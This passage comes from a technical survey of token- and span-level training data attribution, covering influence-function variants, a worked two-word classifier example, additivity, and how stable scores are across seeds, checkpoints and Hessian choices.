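Two other methods avoid splitting the gradient and work directly with the losses of individual tokens. Philipp Kreer, Wilson Wu and colleagues define one of them in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They replace the single set of trained weights with random draws from nearby, in which weights with a lower training loss are more likely. Giving a training text slightly more weight changes this distribution, and the average test loss then changes at a rate of

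$$-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\big).$$

With the sign convention used here, the influence score is the covariance itself. For a language model, $L(z,\theta)$ is a sum of token losses. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, so the token scores add up to the text's score. To a first approximation, each token score is an ordinary damped influence score for that token's loss term.

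For the word pairs they display from Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues use correlations instead of covariances. Correlations are easier to compare across tokens but are no longer additive. They didn't test these token scores by retraining, and their retraining tests on whole examples had mixed results. On a small image network, the method predicted the effects of training on random subsets about as well as EK-FAC. On Pythia-14M, a small language model, its average correlation with the actual losses was only 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient products.

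The other method comes from *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, by Frédéric Berdoz, Luca Lanzendörfer and colleagues. It takes ten training steps that make a generated text more likely and, separately, ten that make it less likely. A training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under the two resulting models. For small steps, this is close to the calculation that Grosse and colleagues use for tokens as prediction targets, because both shift the weights along a rescaled test gradient and compare each token's loss.

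Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the score can't distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones. The token scores also no longer add up to the text's score. If one token's loss changes by 2 and another's by −2, both tokens get a score of 2 while the text gets 0.

Berdoz and colleagues retrained small language models without the 20, 50 or 100 training passages that their method ranked highest for a generated text. For four such texts, this raised the loss more than removing the passages chosen by BM25 and two other methods. For individual tokens, they show only highlighted examples. In one, the model had generated the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", and the method highlighted the same phrase in a training passage. A text search would also have found this match. They acknowledge that the causal role of the highlighted tokens is unverified.

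In a classifier, both methods would produce one score per text, because each text has only one loss. A researcher could still score a span by masking it in a copy of the training text and subtracting the copy's score from the original's (before taking absolute values, in the bidirectional method). Each extra span would require the loss of its masked copy under each set of weights, but no extra gradient. The span's score would again depend on how the classifier reacts to mask tokens.

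## One small example under three definitions

Masking a word, splitting the gradient and differentiating with respect to the input can give the same word three different scores, even when every calculation is exact. A classifier that knows only two words, *a* and *b*, is enough to show this. Let $x_a$ be 1 if a text contains *a* and 0 otherwise, and define $x_b$ in the same way. Both words have a weight of 1 and there is no bias, so the probability of a positive label is

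$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_a+x_b)}}.$$

The training text contains both words (for example, "great fun"), the test text contains only *a* ("great"), and both texts have positive labels. For a positive text, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\,x$, where $x = (x_a, x_b)$ and $1-p$ is the prediction error.

- For the training text, $p = 1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.881$. The error is 0.119 and the gradient is $(-0.119, -0.119)$.
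- For the test text, $p = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. The error is 0.269 and the gradient is $(-0.269, 0)$.

With the identity matrix as the Hessian, and without the constant factor $1/n$, the influence score of the training text is the dot product of the two gradients:

$$0.269\times 0.119 + 0\times 0.119 = 0.032.$$

### Scoring the two words

**Masking.** In this classifier, masking a word sets its input to 0, which is the same as deleting the word or replacing its embedding with zeros. In a transformer, these would be three different edits. Meng and colleagues mention the zero embedding as an alternative to their unknown-word token. The table gives the score of each version of the training text.

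| Words left in the training text | $p$ | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 0.881 | (−0.119, −0.119) | 0.032 |
| *b* | 0.731 | (0, −0.269) | 0 |
| *a* | 0.731 | (−0.269, 0) | 0.072 |
| None | 0.500 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The masked-span influence of *a* is 0.032 − 0 = 0.032, and that of *b* is 0.032 − 0.072 = −0.040.

**Splitting by parameter.** The dot product has one term for each word's weight. The term for *a* is 0.032 and the term for *b* is 0, because the test text doesn't contain *b*. Word-embedding influence splits embeddings the same way. Position-wise influence would also give these numbers, because each word's part of the gradient arises at its own position and nothing mixes the positions.

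**Gradient times input.** As a function of the training inputs, the score is $0.269\,(1-p)\,x_a$. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_a} = 0.269\,\big[(1-p) - p(1-p)\,x_a\big] = 0.269\,(0.119-0.105) = 0.004,$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_b} = -0.269\;p(1-p)\,x_a = -0.269\times 0.105 = -0.028.$$

Both inputs are 1, so multiplying by them changes nothing.

| Definition | *a* | *b* | Sum |
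|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.032 | −0.040 | −0.008 |
| Splitting by parameter | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Gradient times input | 0.004 | −0.028 | −0.024 |

A heatmap based on masking or gradients would mark *b* as the stronger influence, while one based on the parameter split would leave *b* blank.

Both kinds of heatmap are correct, as one training step of size 1 from the weights (1, 1) shows. A step on the full text lowers the test loss by 0.031, and a step on the text without *b* lowers it by 0.066. Including *b* makes the reduction 0.035 smaller, close to the 0.040 that masking predicts. If the step on the full text updates only the weight of *b*, the test loss doesn't change, as the parameter split predicts.

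### Why *b* gets a negative score

The score of *b* is negative because its presence makes the training step on *a* smaller. With *b* present, the model gives the training text's label a probability of 88%. Removing *b* lowers that to 73% and more than doubles the error, so a training step raises the weight of *a* by 0.269 instead of 0.119. The prediction for the test text depends entirely on *a*, so the larger step would improve it more. The negative score doesn't mean that *b* is evidence for a negative label, since its weight is positive.

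*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same mechanism in neural networks. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes less gradient for learning the others. In the paper's example, shifting the training points slightly lets a small network separate two classes along the horizontal axis alone, and the network then doesn't use the vertical axis.

This mechanism may also explain why TracIn+, which masks only the training span, had a label agreement of just 8.60% on MAMS. The spans in that experiment are usually the words that justify the label, so they correspond to *b*. For the opposite label, we can add a word *c* with a weight of −3 and a negative training text containing *a* and *c*. The model gives this text's label a probability of 0.881, and its influence score is −0.032. Masking *c* leaves only *a* with a negative label, so the error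 rises to 0.731 and the score falls to −0.197. The masked-span influence of *c* is therefore −0.032 + 0.197 = 0.165.

So the word that justifies the matching label scores −0.040, while the word that justifies the opposite label scores 0.165. If we sort spans from the largest score down, the text with the opposite label comes first. Zhang and colleagues don't consider this explanation, and one of their results is evidence against it. IF+ subtracts the same two gradients but had a label agreement of 25.66%, much closer to chance. The explanation can hold only if the Hessian, or errors in estimating it, weakened the effect in IF+.

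We can test it with the log-odds loss, for which the gradient of a positive text is $-x$, without the factor $1-p$. If we use this loss for the training text, all three definitions give 0.269 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The disagreement in this example therefore comes entirely from the prediction error. A researcher could divide each gradient in TracIn+ by the prediction error of its own text, masked or unmasked, and see whether label agreement rises. In a transformer the definitions would still differ, because the log-odds aren't a simple sum over words. The corrected scores would also no longer predict the effect of training with the ordinary loss.

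### Which scores add up

Of the three definitions, only the parameter split is additive. Masking both words together gives 0.032 − 0 = 0.032, but the effects of masking each word alone sum to −0.008. The 0.040 difference is the interaction between the words, since the effect of masking *b* depends on whether *a* is still there.

Masking the words one after the other does give scores that add up, but the scores depend on the order. If we mask *a* first, it gets 0.032 and *b* gets 0. If we mask *b* first, it gets −0.040 and *a* gets 0.072. The average over all orders, known as the Shapley value, is 0.052 for *a* and −0.020 for *b*. This is easy to compute for two words, but a text of 20 words has about a million combinations of masked words.

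Gradient times input would add up if doubling all the inputs always doubled the score. Here the prediction error shrinks as the inputs grow, and the sum has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients always add up to the difference from the baseline, a property that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls completeness. With zeros as the baseline, they give 0.054 for *a* and −0.022 for *b*, which add up to 0.032.

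We now have three additive answers for *b*: 0, −0.020 and −0.022. Giving each word half of the score would be additive too. Additivity is useful for a heatmap whose colours should account for the whole score, but we can't infer from it whether the score predicts the effect of any particular change. Additivity matters less if we only need a ranking. For instance, Pezeshkpour and colleagues count how often each token ranks first and never add up the scores.

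Some methods can also split the test text into tokens. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* scores each training token against each test token, and summing over the test tokens gives each training token one score for the whole test text. A text classifier has a single loss for the test text, so no such sum is needed.

The zero for *b* also depends on using the identity matrix as the Hessian. For logistic regression, Koh and Liang give the Hessian as

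$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a positive label for text $i$. The entry that links *a* and *b* is positive as soon as one training text contains both words. Suppose it is 0.5 and the diagonal entries are still 1. The parameter split then gives 0.043 for *a* and −0.021 for *b*, a total of 0.021. Training on the text raises the weight of *b*, and because the two words often occur together, the refitted model needs less weight on *a*. That hurts the test text.

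In their preprint *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) consider influence functions on the full embedding table computationally infeasible, so their score leaves out this kind of competition between words.

### A score needs a stated change

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues argue that researchers often mistake such disagreements for approximation error. They define influence relative to three choices:

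- the behaviour we measure, such as the loss on a test text;
- the intervention, such as removing a training example or giving it more weight;
- the training process that follows, such as a single step or full retraining.

Two methods that differ in any of these estimate different quantities, so their rankings can differ even if both are exact.

They tested this with logistic regression trained on 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 test images, changing one choice at a time. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

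| Choice | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Test loss and margin over the strongest other label | 0.747 |
| Behaviour | Test loss and raw output for the label | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

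The training process makes by far the largest difference. The extra weight of 0.1 is also a larger change than it sounds. If the training loss is an average, as it usually is, adding this weight is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of the image.

On a small convolutional network, the rankings from removal and from extra weight were almost unrelated, with τ between about −0.05 and 0.06. Li and colleagues say the network shows the same qualitative patterns as logistic regression, but on logistic regression a tiny extra weight had matched removal almost perfectly. Perhaps the effect of one image on the network was smaller than the numerical error in refitting it.

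The choice of behaviour also matters for text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, of which 500 had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations copied from other questions. They used average precision to measure how well each score found the faulty examples. Random ranking gets about 0.10. For the wrong answers, scores based on the answer token reached 0.64 to 0.94, while scores based on the loss of the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. The order was reversed for the copied explanations. With plain gradient products, the explanation loss reached 0.596 and the answer margin 0.242.

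Li and colleagues score whole examples, but their scheme also fits the two-word example. Masking changes the intervention, because the model trains on a different text. The parameter split keeps the text but changes the training process, because only one weight moves. Gradient times input is exact for a tiny change to the input, but as an estimate of masking it has an approximation error, giving 0.004 for *a* instead of 0.032.

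The table below compares the main definitions on the same question. The synonym column shows whether "dull" in a training review can get a score for its effect on a test review that contains "boring" but not "dull".

| Score | What changes | Matching retraining experiment | Additive? | Synonyms? | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-span influence | Mask tokens replace the span | Train on the masked copy instead of the original | No | Yes | One gradient per span |
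| Gradient times embedding | The token's embedding shrinks slightly | Shrink the embedding in this text by, say, 1% and retrain | No | Yes | Two gradients per text, covering all tokens |
| Integrated gradients | All embeddings move from a baseline to their real values | None for a single token | Yes, relative to the baseline | Yes | Several gradients per text |
| Word-embedding influence | The text's update to one word's embedding | Skip that update whenever the model trains on the text | Yes, for the embedding table's share | No | Very little |
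| Position-wise influence | The gradient term from one position | Drop that term whenever the model trains on the text | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Segment influence | The labels of some tokens | Train without those labels | Not in general | Yes | One gradient per segment |

The experiments for word-embedding and position-wise influence change the training program instead of the dataset. They are feasible, but they test how the model learns, which is rarely what people want to know when they ask whether a word in the data mattered.

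The synonym column describes transformers. In the two-word classifier, with the identity matrix as the Hessian, masking or gradient times input can give a score to a training word that the test text lacks, as with *b*, but only if the two texts share another word. A transformer's upper layers apply to every word, so masking "dull" changes the gradient of weights that also process "boring", which can affect the score even when the texts share no words. Word-embedding influence leaves those layers out, which is also why it takes so little compute. Yeh and colleagues note that two texts typically share fewer than five words, so each score needs only a few short dot products once the gradients are stored.

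Stating a change clearly doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of its effect. Luo and colleagues tested scores that predict the effect of changing an example's weight. They made that change at several strengths and found no consistent relationship between its strength and its effect on the model.

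## How stable the estimates are

An influence score is of little use if it varies greatly with something that should hardly matter, such as the random seed for training. Researchers have studied four kinds of change, mostly on different kinds of model.

| What changes | Example | Models in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | New starting weights, or a new order of the training data | Image classifiers and one language model |
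| Checkpoint | Scores from an earlier or later point in training | Image classifiers and language models |
| Layer or Hessian approximation | Scores from the last layer instead of the embeddings | Text classifiers, image classifiers and language models |
| Wording | One word missing from the text | Text classifiers |

Nearly all of these experiments score whole examples. We can't assume their results hold for individual words, because a word's influence is usually much smaller than that of the whole example, and the error doesn't shrink by the same factor.

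### Why smaller units are harder

For example, if a training review has an influence of 1.0 on a prediction and the error of the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1.0/0.3, or about 3.3.

Now suppose one span in the review is worth 0.2, and we score it by masking. If the scores of the original review and the masked copy each have an error of $\sigma$, and the two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their difference is

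$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The two texts are almost the same, so their errors should be similar too. With $\rho = 0.9$, the error is $0.3\times\sqrt{0.2} = 0.134$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.2/0.134, or 1.5. Subtracting removes more than half of the error, but the span's influence is only a fifth of the review's.

| Correlation of the two errors (invented) | Error of the span's score | Signal-to-noise ratio |
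|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.134 | 1.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.060 | 3.3 |

If the correlation is 0.9, averaging the scores over five independent training runs would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 3.3. A single word with an effect of 0.05 would need 80 runs, although the two errors are probably more alike when one word is masked than when a phrase is.

Errors are a bigger problem when we look only at the top-scoring word. Suppose 20 words have no influence, and the errors of their masked copies also correlate at 0.9 with one another. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.18, nearly as high as the score of the real span.

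Splitting the gradient by word or position avoids the subtraction that masking requires. But the shares can be large and have opposite signs, so one word's share can have a larger error than the whole text's score. The error from masking depends largely on how correlated the errors in the two subtracted scores are, and nobody seems to have measured that correlation for a text classifier.

### The dispute over fragility

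The best-known doubts about influence functions in neural networks are about how well their estimates match the results of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first tested this on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, using networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They took the test flower with the largest loss and, for the most influential sixth of the training flowers, compared the estimates with the effects of actually removing flowers and retraining.

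With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.508, and the Hessian had no inverse until damping was added. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. For deep image classifiers, the estimates were often wrong. On ImageNet, a very large image dataset, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy.

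With only 25 flowers (a sixth of 150), chance could explain the fall from 0.82 to 0.56. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. The replication wasn't exact, because they chose the 40 training flowers with the largest losses and retrained only the top layer. They did confirm that regularisation helps, and that the estimates for larger image classifiers match retraining poorly.

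They suspect the retraining procedure more than the estimates. Like Koh and Liang, they removed an example and continued training from the existing weights. During this training, the test loss changed smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. The influence formula describes a small move within one minimum, so it can't predict such a jump. The jump is a good reason to doubt the comparison between the estimates and retraining, but it doesn't show that the estimates were right.

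### What the estimates approximate instead

Bae and colleagues give a fuller account of the mismatch. They start with retraining from scratch and change the experiment step by step until it becomes the calculation that influence functions actually perform:

1. Start from the trained weights instead of the original random ones.
2. Penalise moving away from those weights, which is what damping does.
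3. Replace the training labels with the model's own predictions, so that further training has nothing left to improve.
4. Replace the network with a linear approximation.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately, for instance with LiSSA.

The third step deals with early stopping. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, continuing it without one example changes the model mostly because of the extra training, rather than the missing example.

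The first three steps account for most of the mismatch in all their experiments with neural networks. These steps change the question, while the last two introduce errors in answering it. After step 3, the new weights minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i(\theta) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $D_i(\theta)$ measures how far the prediction for example $i$ has moved from the original model's prediction. The model has to get worse at $z$ while keeping its other predictions, and its weights, close to what they were. Bae and colleagues call the result the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence that defines $D_i$. Barez and colleagues present it as a classical way to avoid the original method's unrealistic assumptions.

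To test this, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the true effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
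| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Correlations from only 20 images are rough, but the estimates clearly predict the quantity in the last column far better than the effects of retraining from scratch, which they hardly predict at all. Bae and colleagues also trained a small two-layer transformer language model, and early stopping was the largest source of mismatch there. They didn't test a text classifier, but practitioners usually fine-tune those for only a few epochs, so early stopping probably matters for them too.

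The same idea works for a span if we replace $L(z,\theta)$ in the formula with $L(z,\theta) - L(z_{\setminus s},\theta)$, so that the model gets slightly worse at the original review and slightly better at the masked copy. This would give masked-span influence a target that takes much less compute than full retraining.

But this target is specific to one trained model, because it starts from that model's weights and preserves its predictions. A second model trained on the same data with another seed has its own target, so the two models' scores can differ even when both are accurate. This is a problem for someone who wants to remove a phrase from the data and train a new classifier, but not for someone who wants to know why a particular classifier made a mistake.

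### Different seeds, different scores

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much scores differ between seeds. Their classifiers were small convolutional networks that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, or As from Bs in CoMNIST. They trained four networks that differed only in their starting weights, scored every training image for 200 test images, and compared the networks' rankings in pairs. The overlap in the table is the share of the top 10% of training images that two networks have in common, which would be 10% by chance.

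| Score | MNIST, Spearman | MNIST, overlap | CoMNIST, Spearman | CoMNIST, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.037 | 18.8% | 0.004 | 11.6% |
| Influence function | 0.014 | 26.1% | 0.004 | 26.8% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.830 | 55.8% | 0.937 | 63.0% |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.867 | 55.4% | 0.824 | 34.6% |

Changing only the order of the training data, or only the batch size, gave similar results. Leave-one-out retraining was no more stable than influence functions, although researchers usually treat it as the correct answer. The task is probably the reason. The networks reached 95% to 100% accuracy with about 1,000 very similar images, so removing one image can't have mattered much, and most of the measured effect was noise.

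Much of the high correlation for TracIn could come from the labels. Suppose a score ranks every training image with the test image's label above every image with the other label, and orders the images at random within each group. If the labels are equally common, two such rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 and an overlap of 20%. TracIn clearly does better than that, but a study of text classifiers should still compare rankings among training texts with the same label.

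K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over many models. They compared the averages from two separate sets of 20 models. For TracIn on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.936, up from 0.746 between single models that differed in both starting weights and data order. For influence functions, the correlation stayed at about zero.

That failure may stem from K and Søgaard's use of the exact Hessian, which can have negative eigenvalues. They observed that small changes in damping changed the scores a lot. Suppose one eigenvalue is −0.010. With damping of 0.011, the inverse multiplies the gradient in that direction by 1,000, and with damping of 0.009 it multiplies it by −1,000. Averages of such numbers converge very slowly. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the near-zero correlations may not apply to methods that use it.

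Stable scores can also be wrong. On CoMNIST, gradient products at the final weights had a correlation of 0.909 between networks. But when K and Søgaard planted training images with a marker and a false label, these scores did not identify them, even when averaged over 20 models. A search for shared words is also perfectly stable across seeds, because it doesn't use the model.

### Noise against the effect of one example

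In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the effect of removing a training example as a random quantity, with an average and a spread over training runs. They trained image classifiers on tiny datasets (150 images from three MNIST classes and 500 images from CIFAR-10) so that they could retrain without each image in turn. For each version of the data, they trained ten networks and kept the last five checkpoints of each. The spread was often larger than the average size of the effect.

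Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether each effect differed from zero. The average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10 when the networks had different starting weights, and 0.025 and 0.487 when only the order of the data varied. A few pairs of training and test images had effects that were consistently distinguishable from the noise. They advise trusting influence scores only for such pairs.

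The average p-value of 0.692 is suspiciously high, because a well-calibrated test would average 0.5 even if removing an image never had any effect. The test probably overestimates the noise, which makes the effects look less reliable than they are. It compares every network trained with the image to every network trained without it, including networks with different starting weights. But the average effect is calculated from pairs of networks with the same starting weights, so much of the variation between seeds cancels.

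Matching seeds works the same way as subtracting the score of a masked copy. It makes the two errors similar, so they mostly cancel in the difference.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, try to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs depends on the data. A training example can change this distribution drastically without changing its average. For instance, it might make half the runs more confident in a label and the other half less confident. They also show that influence functions arise in this framework without the assumption that the loss is convex.

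### Two thousand training runs

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) report the most careful leave-one-out test on text in *LoRIF*, a method that reduces the resources influence functions need by storing compressed gradients. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on 1,024 sequences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They chose 50 of these sequences at random before computing any scores.

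The experiment used 50 seeds. For each seed, one model was trained on all the data and 50 models were each trained with one sequence missing, for 2,550 runs in total. Within a seed, the models had the same starting weights and saw the same batches in the same order, except that the batches missing a sequence had seven sequences instead of eight. The measured effects and the influence scores were each averaged over the 50 seeds and then compared for each of 487 test passages.

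The mean Spearman correlation was 0.3966 (95% confidence interval 0.3847 to 0.4082) for LoRIF and 0.3648 (0.3529 to 0.3767) for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. These intervals reflect only the choice of test passages. The same 50 removals were used for every passage, so another set of 50 sequences might give a noticeably different result.

A correlation of 0.4 is much better than the near-zero correlations in the earlier image experiments. Because the examples were chosen at random, the result also holds for typical ones, whereas many tests include only the highest-scored examples. But the correlation still leaves most of the ranking unexplained, even after more averaging than most researchers could run.

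Some of the remaining mismatch could come from noise in the measured effects. If the average over 50 seeds correlated at only 0.5 with the average over another 50 seeds (an invented figure), a perfect method's estimates would correlate with the measured effects at only about $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. A measured correlation of 0.40 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.56. Li and colleagues could estimate this limit from their existing runs by comparing the effects in one half of the seeds with those in the other.

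### The missing study of tokens

No published study seems to measure how much the influence score of a token or span varies across training seeds. The variances that Zhang and colleagues report for TracIn++ and IF++ come closest, but they describe agreement with a reference ranking, not between separately trained models.

Related work on ordinary explanations shows what such a study could look like. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) examines scores for the words in an input text, not for training examples. For each text, the study correlates the word scores from each fine-tuned model with the average scores over models. On a very simple task, the agreement was almost perfect. It fell slightly but significantly when the researchers shuffled the words in the fine-tuning sentences.

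The same measure would work for training texts. A researcher could train a classifier with ten seeds, pick a training review and a test review, and compute the influence of every word in the training review under each model. Correlating each model's scores with the average of the other nine would show whether the heatmap depends on the seed. This test could be repeated for masking, word embeddings and position-wise scores, because the three definitions could differ a lot in stability even on the same models.

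### Influence changes during training

An influence score also depends on when in training we compute it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that networks learn in stages, and that the same example can help at one stage and hurt at another.

They first show this in a toy network that learns the features of eight objects, including a dog, a sparrow and a pine. Early in training, when the network learns to tell animals from plants, the dog example lowers the loss on the sparrow. Later, when the network learns to tell mammals from birds, the dog example raises that loss. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without the dog and tracked the losses over time. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when the removal coincided with the peak in its estimated influence.

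For real text, they turned to the Pythia language models and scored individual tokens by Kreer and colleagues' method, which correlates token losses. They sorted tokens into classes:

- left delimiters, such as opening brackets;
- right delimiters, such as closing brackets;
- formatting tokens, such as line breaks;
- parts of words;
- word endings;
- induction patterns, where tokens repeat a combination that occurred earlier in the text.

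Some tokens belong to several classes and some to none. For each pair of classes, Lee and colleagues averaged the influence over many token pairs and tracked that average through training.

The influence of induction tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 training steps, seemed to peak at about 30,000 steps, and then declined. This fits earlier research on when Pythia models learn to continue repeated patterns. Left and right delimiters helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart.

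These are among the few results on how token influence varies, and an experiment partly supports one of them. In a small language model, giving induction patterns extra weight just as the induction ability was forming sped up its development more than doing so earlier. But the results are averages over classes, and an average over thousands of token pairs can have a high signal-to-noise ratio even if no single pair has a reliable score.

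Adding up scores over checkpoints can hide changes in the sign of influence. A training text with a score of 3 at an early checkpoint and −3 at a late one gets a TracIn score of zero, although it mattered at both. Lee and colleagues accept that the sum may still describe the total effect correctly. They studied language models trained from scratch, and a classifier that starts from a pretrained model and trains for a few epochs may go through fewer sign changes, or none.

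When Vitel and Chhabra removed mislabelled texts in their experiments with text classifiers, scores from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss worked better than those from the last epoch or from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.

### Errors that build up along the way

TracIn and other methods that follow the training run have their own errors, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* Their target is narrower than leave-one-out retraining. They leave an example out of a single training step, replay all the later steps as before, and measure the change in the final loss.

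With plain gradient descent, the estimate for an example $z$ at step $t$ is

$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{k=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_k H_k)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_t),$$

where $T$ is the last step and $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $k$. The gradient at the right gives the initial change to the weights, and each factor in the product carries that change through one later step. TracIn leaves out the product and measures the effect on the test loss straight away.

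Most transformers are trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size and adds some momentum from earlier steps. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients, which the formula above doesn't account for. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each version's estimates and the measured effects.

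| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

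For both language models, the right optimiser raises the correlation by about three quarters or more. Each training step adds a small error, because the formula approximates the network as linear around its current weights, and a higher learning rate makes these errors larger. The estimates are also worse for examples from early in training, because their effects pass through more steps.

None of these models is a text classifier, but people usually train text classifiers with AdamW too. The mismatch could be especially important for word-embedding influence. A rare word's embedding has a gradient of zero in most batches, so AdamW's estimate of the gradient's usual size is small, and the embedding moves unusually far when the word does appear. A TracIn score based on plain gradients would give rare words too little credit compared with common ones.

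### The choice of layer and Hessian

In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments on text classifiers, the best layer for computing the score differed between models. Yeh and colleagues argue against using the last layer, but note in their preprint that their argument may not apply when training changes only that layer or when the model generates text. The choice of layer affects a heatmap over words because it changes both the total score and how a gradient split divides it.

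How the Hessian is treated can matter just as much, at least for language models. In a second LoRIF test, Li and colleagues retrained GPT-2 small on random halves of a set of about 233,000 training sequences and checked whether the summed scores predicted the outcome.

| Score | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Gradient products, compressed 64-fold | 0.058 |
| LoGRA, compressed 1,024-fold | 0.137 |
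| LoGRA, compressed 256-fold | 0.214 |
| LoGRA, compressed 64-fold | 0.312 |
| EK-FAC, uncompressed | 0.394 |

The first and fourth rows use equally compressed gradients, and adding an approximate Hessian raises the correlation from 0.058 to 0.312. Leaving out the Hessian barely changed Pezeshkpour and colleagues' rankings for BERT classifiers, but they used heavy damping, far fewer weights and a different kind of task. Both results would need to be checked on a new model.

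Compression needn't be a problem for spans if the researcher compresses the gradients of the review and its masked copy with the same random projection. Subtracting the two compressed gradients then gives exactly the projection of the difference between the original gradients, so the error stays in proportion to that difference. If the two texts had separate projections, the errors would not cancel.

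### Small edits to the text

In text classifiers, Han and colleagues found that deleting one token from a test pair could replace nearly seven of its ten most influential training examples. Span scores are meant to measure this sensitivity, and every span would get zero if masking never changed a text's score. In a score for a whole example, though, the same sensitivity looks like a defect.

A span score needs to be compared with the effects of edits that shouldn't matter. Suppose masking "unfulfilling" changes a review's influence by 0.2. This is weak evidence that "unfulfilling" is special if masking "the" or "a" in the same review typically changes the influence by 0.15, but much better evidence if the typical change is 0.01. This check requires a few extra gradients per review and no retraining.

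The control has to use the same kind of edit. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' tests, removing a token changed the top of the ranking far more often than replacing one did. Comparing a masked adjective with a swapped synonym would therefore mix up the effect of the word with the effect of the edit type. The control spans should also be as long as the span being tested, since masking four words usually disturbs a text more than masking one.

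## How token and span scores are tested

A masked-span score is a prediction that an experiment can check. If the word "unfulfilling" in a training review has a score of 0.02 for some test review, masking the word and retraining the model should raise the test loss by 0.02. Researchers have rarely run this experiment. Most have used tests that need less computation, but an incorrect score can also pass those tests.

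### What each test can miss

The most convincing test is to make the exact change that the score describes and then retrain the model. The change has to match the score because Li and colleagues found that different changes can produce different rankings even when every calculation is exact. Jain and colleagues ran such a test for segment influence and got a correlation of 0.89, though only for a linear model.

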